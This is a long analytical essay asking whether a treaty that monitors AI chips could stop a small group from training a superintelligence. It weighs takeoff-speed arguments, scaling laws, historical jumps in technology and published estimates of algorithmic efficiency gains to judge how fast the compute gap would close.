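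*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes Hanson as giving much less than a 1% chance that one AI suddenly outgrows everyone else and its goals change radically along the way. He reasons that sudden large advances, advances that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, and that all three together are rarer still. But chip monitoring could fail even without secrecy. If somebody published a method for training a superintelligence on sixteen chips, any small group could try it.

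### Why a worse version should come first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) starts from Greenblatt's point against Byrnes that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a thing first, because it is easier. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still be extremely valuable and would transform the economy, so wealthy companies and governments would build it and invest heavily in improving it. By the time anyone had the better version, the world would already be full of AI nearly as good.

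Christiano turned this into a forecast about economic growth. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expects output to double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

He also answers the comparison with apes by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their lack of both is weak evidence of how hard those abilities are to reach. Once our ancestors' survival came to depend on learning from one another, those abilities improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful abilities from the start, so progress should be steadier. I mostly agree with this as an account of AI so far. Language models were mediocre, then useful, then very valuable, and investment grew at each step.

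The argument does need large actors who are free to act, however, and a treaty would hold them back.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have been more effective by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. As computing became cheaper, simpler programs that relied on massive search or learning overtook the hand-crafted ones.

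The scaling hypothesis carries this forward: a simple learning method will keep gaining abilities as developers give it a larger network, more data and more compute. In 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues measured how pretraining loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, changes with training compute C. They found roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The 2,500-fold gap between sixteen H100s and Grok 4 would lower it by about a third. Such a shallow curve explains why companies build enormous clusters, since each further step costs several times as much as the last.

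Whether this protects a monitoring scheme depends on how ideas and compute combine. They may be complements, meaning that a good idea helps a developer more if it has more chips. For example, if the advantage of a new method doubled with every tenfold increase in training compute, a run 2,500 times larger would get about ten times more benefit from it. If a small group and a frontier company both adopted the method, the gap in effective compute between them would then widen from a factor of 2,500 to about 26,000.

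But ideas can also replace compute. A report on takeoff speeds from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, assumes that a very large but uncertain amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, given a few years of experiments. Better ideas then reduce that amount. Someone can fully accept the scaling hypothesis and still think the requirement will one day fall below the amount of compute that can be used without monitoring, because the hypothesis is about what more compute can do with today's methods and doesn't set a minimum for other methods.

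### Which version would keep chip monitoring sound

People who reject the idea of a basement superintelligence can be making quite different claims, and the differences matter a lot for a treaty.

Hanson mostly claims that no compact insight exists. If he is right, a group that needed a 2,500-fold saving would have to combine many small improvements, for example 43 of 20% each. A small team is unlikely to find that many alone. A sudden discovery would not defeat monitoring, but monitoring could still become less effective over time as the rest of the world found and published the improvements.

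Sutton's lesson fits better with the claim that a compact insight may exist but works only at scale. Monitoring would then be effective, because anyone using the insight to build a superintelligence would need a visible data centre. This holds only if "at scale" means more compute than sixteen chips can supply in a year or two. An insight that needed 10^22 FLOP would also depend on scale, but a small group with sixteen chips could supply that in 18 days.

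Christiano's argument, probably the most influential one against a sudden takeoff, supports a different claim, that large actors will reach any such insight before small ones do. This is reassuring in a world without a treaty, where the large actors would have better AI to defend themselves with. But it gives very little support to a treaty that relies on chip monitoring, less than the other arguments do. Such a treaty holds back the companies that obey it, which gives a small group time to catch up, and a method that a large laboratory discovers can leak. At most, a large laboratory might notice the danger first and warn the inspectors.

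### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt to find out how often one discovery puts a technology far ahead of its trend. The researchers collected technologies that looked likely to contain jumps, chose a measure for each, and calculated its earlier rate of progress. They expressed the size of a jump in years of progress at that earlier rate. If a measure stood at 600 units and was rising by two a year, and an invention took it to 800 five years later, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

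Researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century of progress that were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, AI Impacts treats this frequency as a loose upper limit. Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

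Neither of the AI cases, image recognition and chess, contained a large jump ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead, and this is a weak test because the contest had just two earlier years of results. Chess is a better test, because the ratings of the best programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

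Several of the ten jumps reflect spending more than insight. The Pyramid of Djoser and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, were built because somebody decided to pay for something huge. Jumps were also much more common in features like size and height, which people can increase by sacrificing everything else, than in measures of how well a product did its job. None of the six trends in those measures contained a large jump. The compute needed to reach a given capability seems more like those six trends, though they are a small sample.

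A jump worth a century of progress can also be a small factor if the field moves slowly. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes, a factor of 35. Most of the ten events fall far short of the 2,500-fold saving that a small group would need.

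Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful, a gain of more than 2,000-fold and, by AI Impacts' measure, some 7,000 years of progress at once. Grace lists several possible explanations: a newly discovered physical process, a huge investment, the fact that physicists understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a large scale, and a threshold in the mechanism, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Half a critical mass doesn't make a slightly worse bomb, so Christiano's starting point, that a slightly worse version comes first, fails here.

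The insight behind the atomic bomb still didn't put one within reach of a small group. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, most of it for plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, and AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Because these materials are hard to produce, international inspectors can track them even though the physics has been public for decades. This is the best historical model for an algorithmic insight that leaves hardware monitoring effective. But gas centrifuges later made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide. Physics also sets the critical mass for a bomb, whereas no known law sets the minimum compute for a superintelligence.

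Superconductors are a precedent that fits this view less well. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists took the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 two researchers at an IBM laboratory, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, abandoned the usual metal alloys and found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. A related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin the next year. That was only about three times the supposed limit, but reaching it required no industrial programme, and the experts' reasons for expecting a limit did not apply to these ceramics.

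Steady progress could also suddenly change what people can do below a limit of sixteen chips, because that limit is a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster and flew farther for 16 years, and they broke the record for crossing the Atlantic by a wide margin as soon as their range was long enough to cross it.

### The transformer

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Earlier language models, such as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), processed a sentence one word after another. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of sums in parallel. Its central step fits on one line:

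attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the words, and d is the length of a row in Q or K. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for how relevant each word is to each other word. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to average the rows of V.

The transformer comes closer to a compact insight than any other idea in modern AI, and finding it took little hardware. The larger of the two main models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using about 2×10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would do that in an hour. No monitoring scheme now under discussion would have detected a training run that small.

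After those three and a half days, however, the researchers had a better translation program. OpenAI, which hadn't invented the transformer, used it for GPT-1 a year later. GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, and GPT-4 took more than a million times as much. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the transformer's lead over LSTMs also grows with the size of the training run, so the inventors' test runs benefited less from the idea than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

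The transformer's history is good evidence that an important idea can be short, take few resources to find and still be harmless without a large cluster. It is weaker evidence for Hanson's view that architecture matters only modestly. It also shows that a large company finding an idea first gives little protection, since Google's researchers published the transformer and a rival was building on it within a year. Under a working treaty, another idea this important would probably spread just as fast, and the treaty would have to rely entirely on the idea needing a large cluster to be dangerous.

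### The reply that past methods were all of one family

Believers in a compact insight can accept nearly all of this history and still deny that it settles the question. The smooth scaling curves, the small improvements and the transformer all come from neural networks that learn by gradual adjustment from very large amounts of data, and the same patterns may not hold for a different kind of system. Similarly, somebody in 1935 who had studied a thousand years of chemical explosives would not have forecast anything like the atomic bomb.

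Yudkowsky complained that arguments from precedent turn into "reference class tennis", where each side picks the comparison that suits it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the same objection, arguing that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity, one should work out what the explosion would do rather than rely on a trend in past growth rates. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that he claims only a weak starting estimate. He says dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over millions of years, but growth rates have suddenly and lastingly jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He concludes that one more new factor is unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless there is a specific reason to expect it.

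That seems the right standard. The physicists who expected a nuclear bomb had such a reason, because by 1939 they had measured how much energy a splitting uranium atom releases. Yudkowsky offered a looser one, guessing that human scientists waste so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that fixing this alone would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy with no idea how to build a car. A measurement of how little computing a brain needs would be much closer to the physicists' evidence.

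Researchers have also tried more than one family of methods. Cyc, Eurisko and the hand-crafted programs in Sutton's essay all took different approaches, but they lost during decades when computing kept getting cheaper, which favoured methods that could use more of it. Sutton remarks that if computing power stayed constant, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A treaty would create roughly that situation for everyone below the limit, and some of the researchers who now work on enormous training runs would have a strong reason to look for methods that do well on sixteen chips.

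## The view that steady efficiency gains will outrun hardware limits

Chip monitoring could also fail without a breakthrough, if better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to train a given capability until it falls below the monitoring threshold. Someone who expects this can agree with Hanson that progress comes from many small improvements, and with Sutton that it has taken a lot of hardware. They only have to assume as well that improvements accumulate and that other people can copy them.

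Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who helped Scher draft the treaty, presents the argument as a warning to governments. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress is one of five he rates almost impossible to reverse, which is easy to believe, since nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. He treats radically more efficient kinds of AI as a separate and more speculative danger, so this part of his case doesn't depend on anyone inventing one.

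Barnett expects trouble both inside and outside the monitored data centres. Inside them, a training run just under the legal limit would produce a more capable model every year, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. The draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year, in three years a run of that size will achieve what takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. If they improve tenfold a year, it will by then match a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

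Small clusters outside the data centres would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett argues that control through hardware would probably become infeasible once, for example, a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A top gaming card has about a hundredth of the computing power of sixteen H100s, so a treaty with a sixteen-chip limit would start to fail long before then. Governments could lower the limit to four chips or one, but they could hardly inspect everyone who owns a gaming card.

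How soon efficiency gains outrun hardware limits depends on their rate, and Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. After two years, a rate of 3× cuts the compute requirement ninefold and a rate of 60× cuts it 3,600-fold. If the higher rate is right, a treaty that was expected to be safe for years based on the lower rate would already have failed.

### A scaling law with a calendar in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the figure of 3×, and most later work starts from theirs. They collected test results for more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. All the results came from three standard collections of text, two taken from Wikipedia and one, the Penn Treebank, mostly from newspapers. The researchers began with an existing scaling law:

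L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. A / N^α is the error that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the error that comes from having limited text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. Ho and colleagues then let both errors shrink with time:

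L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, and Y₀ is a fixed reference year. The new constants a and b measure how quickly the field learned to get more out of the same parameters and the same text. A later model has a lower loss for the same N and D, as if it were larger and had seen more text. For fixed N and D, effective parameters grow at a rate of a/α per year and effective data at b/β. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of these rates. If better methods doubled both effective parameters and effective data every 16 months, for example, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

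Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of roughly eight months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, checking each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference keeps the central figure but gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

That interval is very wide when converted to yearly rates. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8× a year, halving every two months is 64×, and halving every 22 months is less than 1.5×. The study usually cited for 3× is therefore compatible with nearly every figure proposed since, including 60×, although Ho and colleagues see reason to doubt the fastest rates.

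The formula also assumes that every developer has methods of the same quality on any given date, which is plainly false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially devastating. The study also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers do to a model afterwards.

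Ho and colleagues themselves raised the caveat most relevant to a small group. Extended from 2014 to 2023, their rate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, but they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They wrote that they had no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones by using every modern improvement. A group with two servers would be attempting something close to that.

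### The cheapest model at each level

The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. Without relying on a scaling law, he took models released between 2023 and 2025 and measured their capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. He set a threshold at every five points on the index. For each threshold, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, plotted their compute against their release dates and drew the best-fitting line. The slope shows how fast the training FLOP needed for that capability fell.

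Scher then averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the thresholds he trusted more. The result was a 57-fold fall per year, which he rounds to 60, or a halving about every two months. The median slope was only 16-fold per year.

Most of the difference comes from a few very steep lines. At the 45-point threshold, the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less. Anthropic was already better at training, so the method counts a gap between two companies as progress over time. Without the 45-point threshold, Scher's weighted mean falls from 57 to about 25.

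Critics suspected that the whole result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, two models trained with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The analysis still shows fast progress, but the mean is sensitive to which models are included, so the median is the better summary.

Other features of the method push the estimate up. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on the kinds of test in the index, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also use more inference compute reasoning before they answer, which raises their scores without adding to the training compute that Scher counts. His data also lack weaker early models, so GPT-4 appears as the first to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. A model trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest thresholds earlier, and leaving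 it out makes the later fall in training compute look bigger than it was.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make a high rate more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, which was released in 2024, and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year. Training the newer model took 7.8×10^23 FLOP, or about four years on sixteen H100s.

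Scher's overall estimate of the rate was 20× a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about 66 on the index after 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. Scher expected somebody to reach 65 within a year using about 1.9×10^23 FLOP. One of his critics, who took his data at face value and partly deferred to him, guessed 3×10^23. Sixteen H100s can do 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. If either figure is right, by September 2026 a small group's yearly computing budget would be enough, or nearly enough, to train a model about as good as one of the best open-weight models from a year earlier.

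### The guesses of 4× and 10×

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a lower figure in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as guessing that the rate is "maybe ~4x/year", a halving every six months. His guess deserves more weight than most because he can see experiments that outsiders can't. But he gave no range, and the guess predates most of the progress of the last two years.

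Ho's newsletter post gives the latest overall estimate from Epoch AI, though it is his own view and not the institute's. He now puts the rate at about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and admits that his answer might change from day to day. Even so, the 10× estimate is more than three times the figure that his own study made famous.

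Ho moved partly because of newer studies that cover recent models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), he and several other researchers put many different tests on one scale of capability and then fitted a simple line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe, so that only the compute differed. They then used k to calculate b, the quality of the methods behind a model, for every model in the data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 units a year and k was 0.168, which implies an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Among the models that got the most out of their compute, the gain was 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. The weak point is the estimate of k, which is based on only 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama.

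Direct comparisons between models give lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Epoch AI calculates from this that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Because the gains compound, that modest range in the yearly rate becomes a total saving of between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years.

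Ho also finds his own figure of 10× a year hard to reconcile with what researchers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should use compute about a million times more efficiently, but the two designs aren't different enough to explain such a gain. He suspects that better data explains much of it, and that some improvements look large only because developers kept using them in bigger runs.

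### Getting there first and catching up

Some of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Scher measured how fast the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Forecasting what the leading companies will build next requires knowing how much new methods improve the most capable models beyond what anyone has reached. That is harder to measure, because it means estimating how well old methods would have done with amounts of compute that nobody tried them with.

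Catching up is usually easier than leading. The leader has shown that it can be done, and has often published or leaked some of the method. Leaders also tend to waste compute, because they care more about being first than about using compute efficiently. Above all, a follower can train on the leader's output through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute. The saving disappears if the compute used to train BERT is included.

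Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a small group that succeeded under a treaty would be the first and would have no teacher model to copy. The fast rates measure how quickly people reproduce existing models, which Barnett's scheme would let everyone keep running because they aren't catastrophically dangerous. To go beyond those models, the group should expect efficiency to improve at something closer to the frontier rate, which could still be 6× or 9× a year if the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone* are right.

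The protection lasts only until someone else builds a superintelligence. If a company finished one before the treaty took effect, or a government trained one in secret, others could try to imitate it and the faster rate would apply. Distilling today's models would still save a small group compute at the start, but Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't raise the highest level of capability a given amount of compute can reach.

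### Years to the threshold

Suppose the efficiency gain is a factor r every year. After t years the compute requirement has fallen by r^t, and a gap closes when r^t equals the gap. So:

years = ln(gap) / ln(r)

The central estimate of the compute gap between sixteen H100s and Grok 4 is 2,500-fold. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the gap closes in ln(2,500) / ln(3) = 7.82 / 1.10, or 7.1 years. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and for gaps of 300 and 50,000. The 50,000 gap applies if a superintelligence needs ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

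| Gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Gap of 300 | Gap of 2,500 | Gap of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 5.2 years | 7.1 years | 9.8 years |
| 4× | Amodei's guess | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 4.7 years |
| 20× | Scher's overall view | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 60× | Scher's weighted mean | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

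The rate matters much more than the gap. Making the gap twenty times larger, from 2,500 to 50,000, adds less than 40% to the time, while raising the rate twentyfold, from 3× to 60×, cuts the time by nearly three quarters. The estimate therefore depends much more on how efficiency is measured than on whether the largest run took 5×10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

If algorithmic efficiency has improved 60× a year since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a small group could begin a training run to match it in mid-2027. At 10× a year the run could begin around the end of 2028, and at 3× in the summer of 2032. The run itself would take another year. These dates may be too late, because OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Starting from GPT-5, the compute gap is about 500-fold, which gains of 10× a year would close in 2.7 years.

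Barnett's single consumer GPU does about a hundredth of the work of sixteen H100s, so the gap grows to a factor of 250,000. Closing it would take 11.3 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, 5.4 years at 10× and 3.0 years at 60×. On the central estimate of 10×, a government that lowered the limit on unmonitored hardware to one consumer GPU would gain about two years.

All this assumes that the trend continues, but it can't continue forever. At 10× a year for ten years, the compute for a model like Grok 4 would fall to 5×10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about two minutes, and hardly anybody expects that. There must be some minimum amount of compute required, and no one knows whether it is more or less than sixteen chips can do in a year. The formula also applies only to catching up with a model that already exists, so the column for 50,000 is a guess.

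### If the largest runs stopped

Researchers measured all of these rates while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. A treaty would end that growth, and several people think it would also slow the efficiency gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that some of the apparent progress comes from a few older improvements that become more valuable as training runs get bigger, rather than from a steady stream of new methods. The apparent progress would have been much smaller if the runs had stayed the same size.

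An amateur competition gives an idea of how fast methods improve on small, fixed hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a language model of at most about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100s, half the number the draft treaty would leave uninspected. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) combines the speedrun's records with what is known about GPT-2, a model of the same kind from 2019. It finds an efficiency gain of about 1.6× a year with the training data held fixed, or about 30-fold in seven years. Including better data and better use of it, the gain was about 2.2× a year, or 300-fold in all. At 3× a year the total would have been over 2,000-fold, and at 10× ten-million-fold.

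With efficiency gains of 2.2× a year, a 2,500-fold gap takes almost ten years to close, and at 1.6× it takes more than sixteen. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a similar result by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At small scales, they could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred.

I would not take the speedrun as a forecast for a small group, because its rules fix the model's size and training text, and a group trying to build something dangerous could change both. A run of 2×10^23 FLOP is also far larger than anything in the competition. Gundlach thinks efficiency at this scale could improve by several more powers of ten, certainly if contestants could make bigger changes to the design. But the speedrun is the closest thing to a controlled test of progress on a few chips, and its rate is well below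 those that suggest Barnett's window is nearly shut.

A treaty would also cut off the supply of stronger models to distill. Followers have been able to copy a stronger model every few months because companies kept building them. If companies stopped, a small group could keep distilling the models of 2026 but would learn less and less from them. Many of the people who now find improvements for frontier companies would lose the large experiments they rely on. It is uncertain how much that would slow them, because nobody has ever stopped frontier training.

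### Signs that the rate is changing

The rates in the table are averages over several years, and recent evidence suggests that progress has been uneven. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the pretraining loss of models the company has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

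Multiplying anything in the table by seven would be a mistake, because the loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when it finds better methods, and OpenAI seems to have done both at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gives what looks like the simplest explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the larger clusters it had acquired in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

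Even on gw's reading, the episode is a problem for anyone who wants to base a treaty's schedule on an average rate of improvement. If improvements can pile up for two years and then arrive together, inspectors who expected the gap to close slowly could find most of it gone within a few months.

AI systems now do some of the research too, which could speed up efficiency gains further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks their work has already made AI progress about twice as fast, and that a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't cancelled the benefit. He adds that progress might still be much slower if training runs could no longer grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, and found that it kept accelerating by itself in 49% of simulations.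 The result depended most on the rate of efficiency gains. Acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out any need for larger training runs or for compute to run experiments, so it probably makes acceleration look easier than it would be under a treaty.

If the rate is anywhere near 10×, a treaty that only covers chips would delay development by a few years. Barnett concludes that governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. He would restrict work that makes AI more capable in general. These restrictions would be much less useful once AI systems could do that work themselves, because inspectors can interview human researchers but have no similar way to find out what a few copies of a model are working on in private.

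## What past efficiency gains consisted of

The problem that efficiency gains pose for a treaty depends on the scale at which they work, as well as how fast they come. Published methods that work as well on sixteen chips as on 100,000 bring a small group closer to the frontier, but a group could copy every method that pays off only in enormous runs and remain far behind. Several researchers have broken down the measured gains to see which case is closer to the truth for language models. Their results give chip monitoring some support, but less than it first appears, because a year on sixteen modern chips is no longer a small training run.

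### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A scale-dependent improvement is a change in method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. A scale-independent change that halves the compute needed to train a tiny model also halves it for a huge one.

The transformer is the best-measured case. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and older LSTM models at a range of sizes on the same web text. They then fitted a curve to each:

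transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss they assume would remain with unlimited compute. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer's loss is 3.47 above that floor. The LSTM gets equally close when 39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 3.47, which takes about 6×10^15 FLOP, so the transformer's efficiency gain at this size is about 6. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, the gain keeps growing:

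| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6×10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 4×10^18 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 2×10^21 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 1.3×10^24 | 1,300 |
| 2×10^23 | 2×10^27 | 10,000 |

Only the first row lies fully within the range of the experiments. The other rows extrapolate the curves, and rounding in the exponents alone could change the last row by a factor of two.

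Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. A company with 2,500 times a small group's compute would therefore gain about twenty times as much from switching to it. Defenders of chip monitoring hope that efficiency gains follow this pattern.

The last row is less reassuring. Sixteen H100s perform 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, the same number that Gundlach and colleagues use as the compute frontier of 2025. Their number is this low because, as Epoch AI explains, they follow a trend line for notable models in general, which runs far below the largest models. A small group with sixteen H100s would therefore count as a large developer in this research. If somebody found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, sixteen chips could match in a year what a transformer would need 2×10^27 FLOP to do, about twice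 the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. Even a method whose gains depend strongly on scale can therefore make a sixteen-chip limit ineffective.

### Two large changes and a pile of small ones

To see what else had contributed, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. With plain gradient descent, it needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as much compute as with the modern rule for turning errors into parameter adjustments. It needed 1.87 times as much when it rescaled the numbers after each layer instead of before it, 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding word order, and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each unit responds. Changing the schedule that shrinks the adjustments during training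 made less than 5% difference.

These factors don't multiply. When the researchers restored four older components at once, they expected the model to need about 3.4 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than a complete Model T because the parts don't suit each other. A group that hopes to close a 2,500-fold gap by stacking dozens of 20% improvements may therefore fall short.

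The other large change was in the balance between model size and training text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The scaling law that Kaplan and his colleagues published in 2020 favoured larger models, and developers followed it. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that about twenty tokens per parameter works better, and that size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion.

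Correcting the balance made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP, but by Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP and about 9 at 2×10^23. The correction is one number, so anyone can apply it for free, but nobody working at 10^20 FLOP would have had much reason to look for it. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar pattern from a separate study, in which the improvements that raise capability most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

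Gundlach and colleagues then projected the gains to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier run in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better balance for 3.7, and all the improvements that work equally well at any scale for about 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total is calculated from logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72%, the better balance for 16%, and the rest for 12%. The actual frontier in 2023 was much higher, since GPT-4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as their figure. At that scale, the two large changes would account for an even larger share of the gain.

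If this analysis is right, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company invents nothing and trains the same design every year with more compute. Its models' efficiency will appear to grow by about 63% a year if they are compared with LSTMs, but not at all if they are compared with ordinary transformers.

### How far to trust the projection

The experiments behind this took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and the largest models had under 30 million parameters. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, whose estimate the study was meant to explain, gives its results considerable weight. But he notes that they depend on extrapolating the curves across five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

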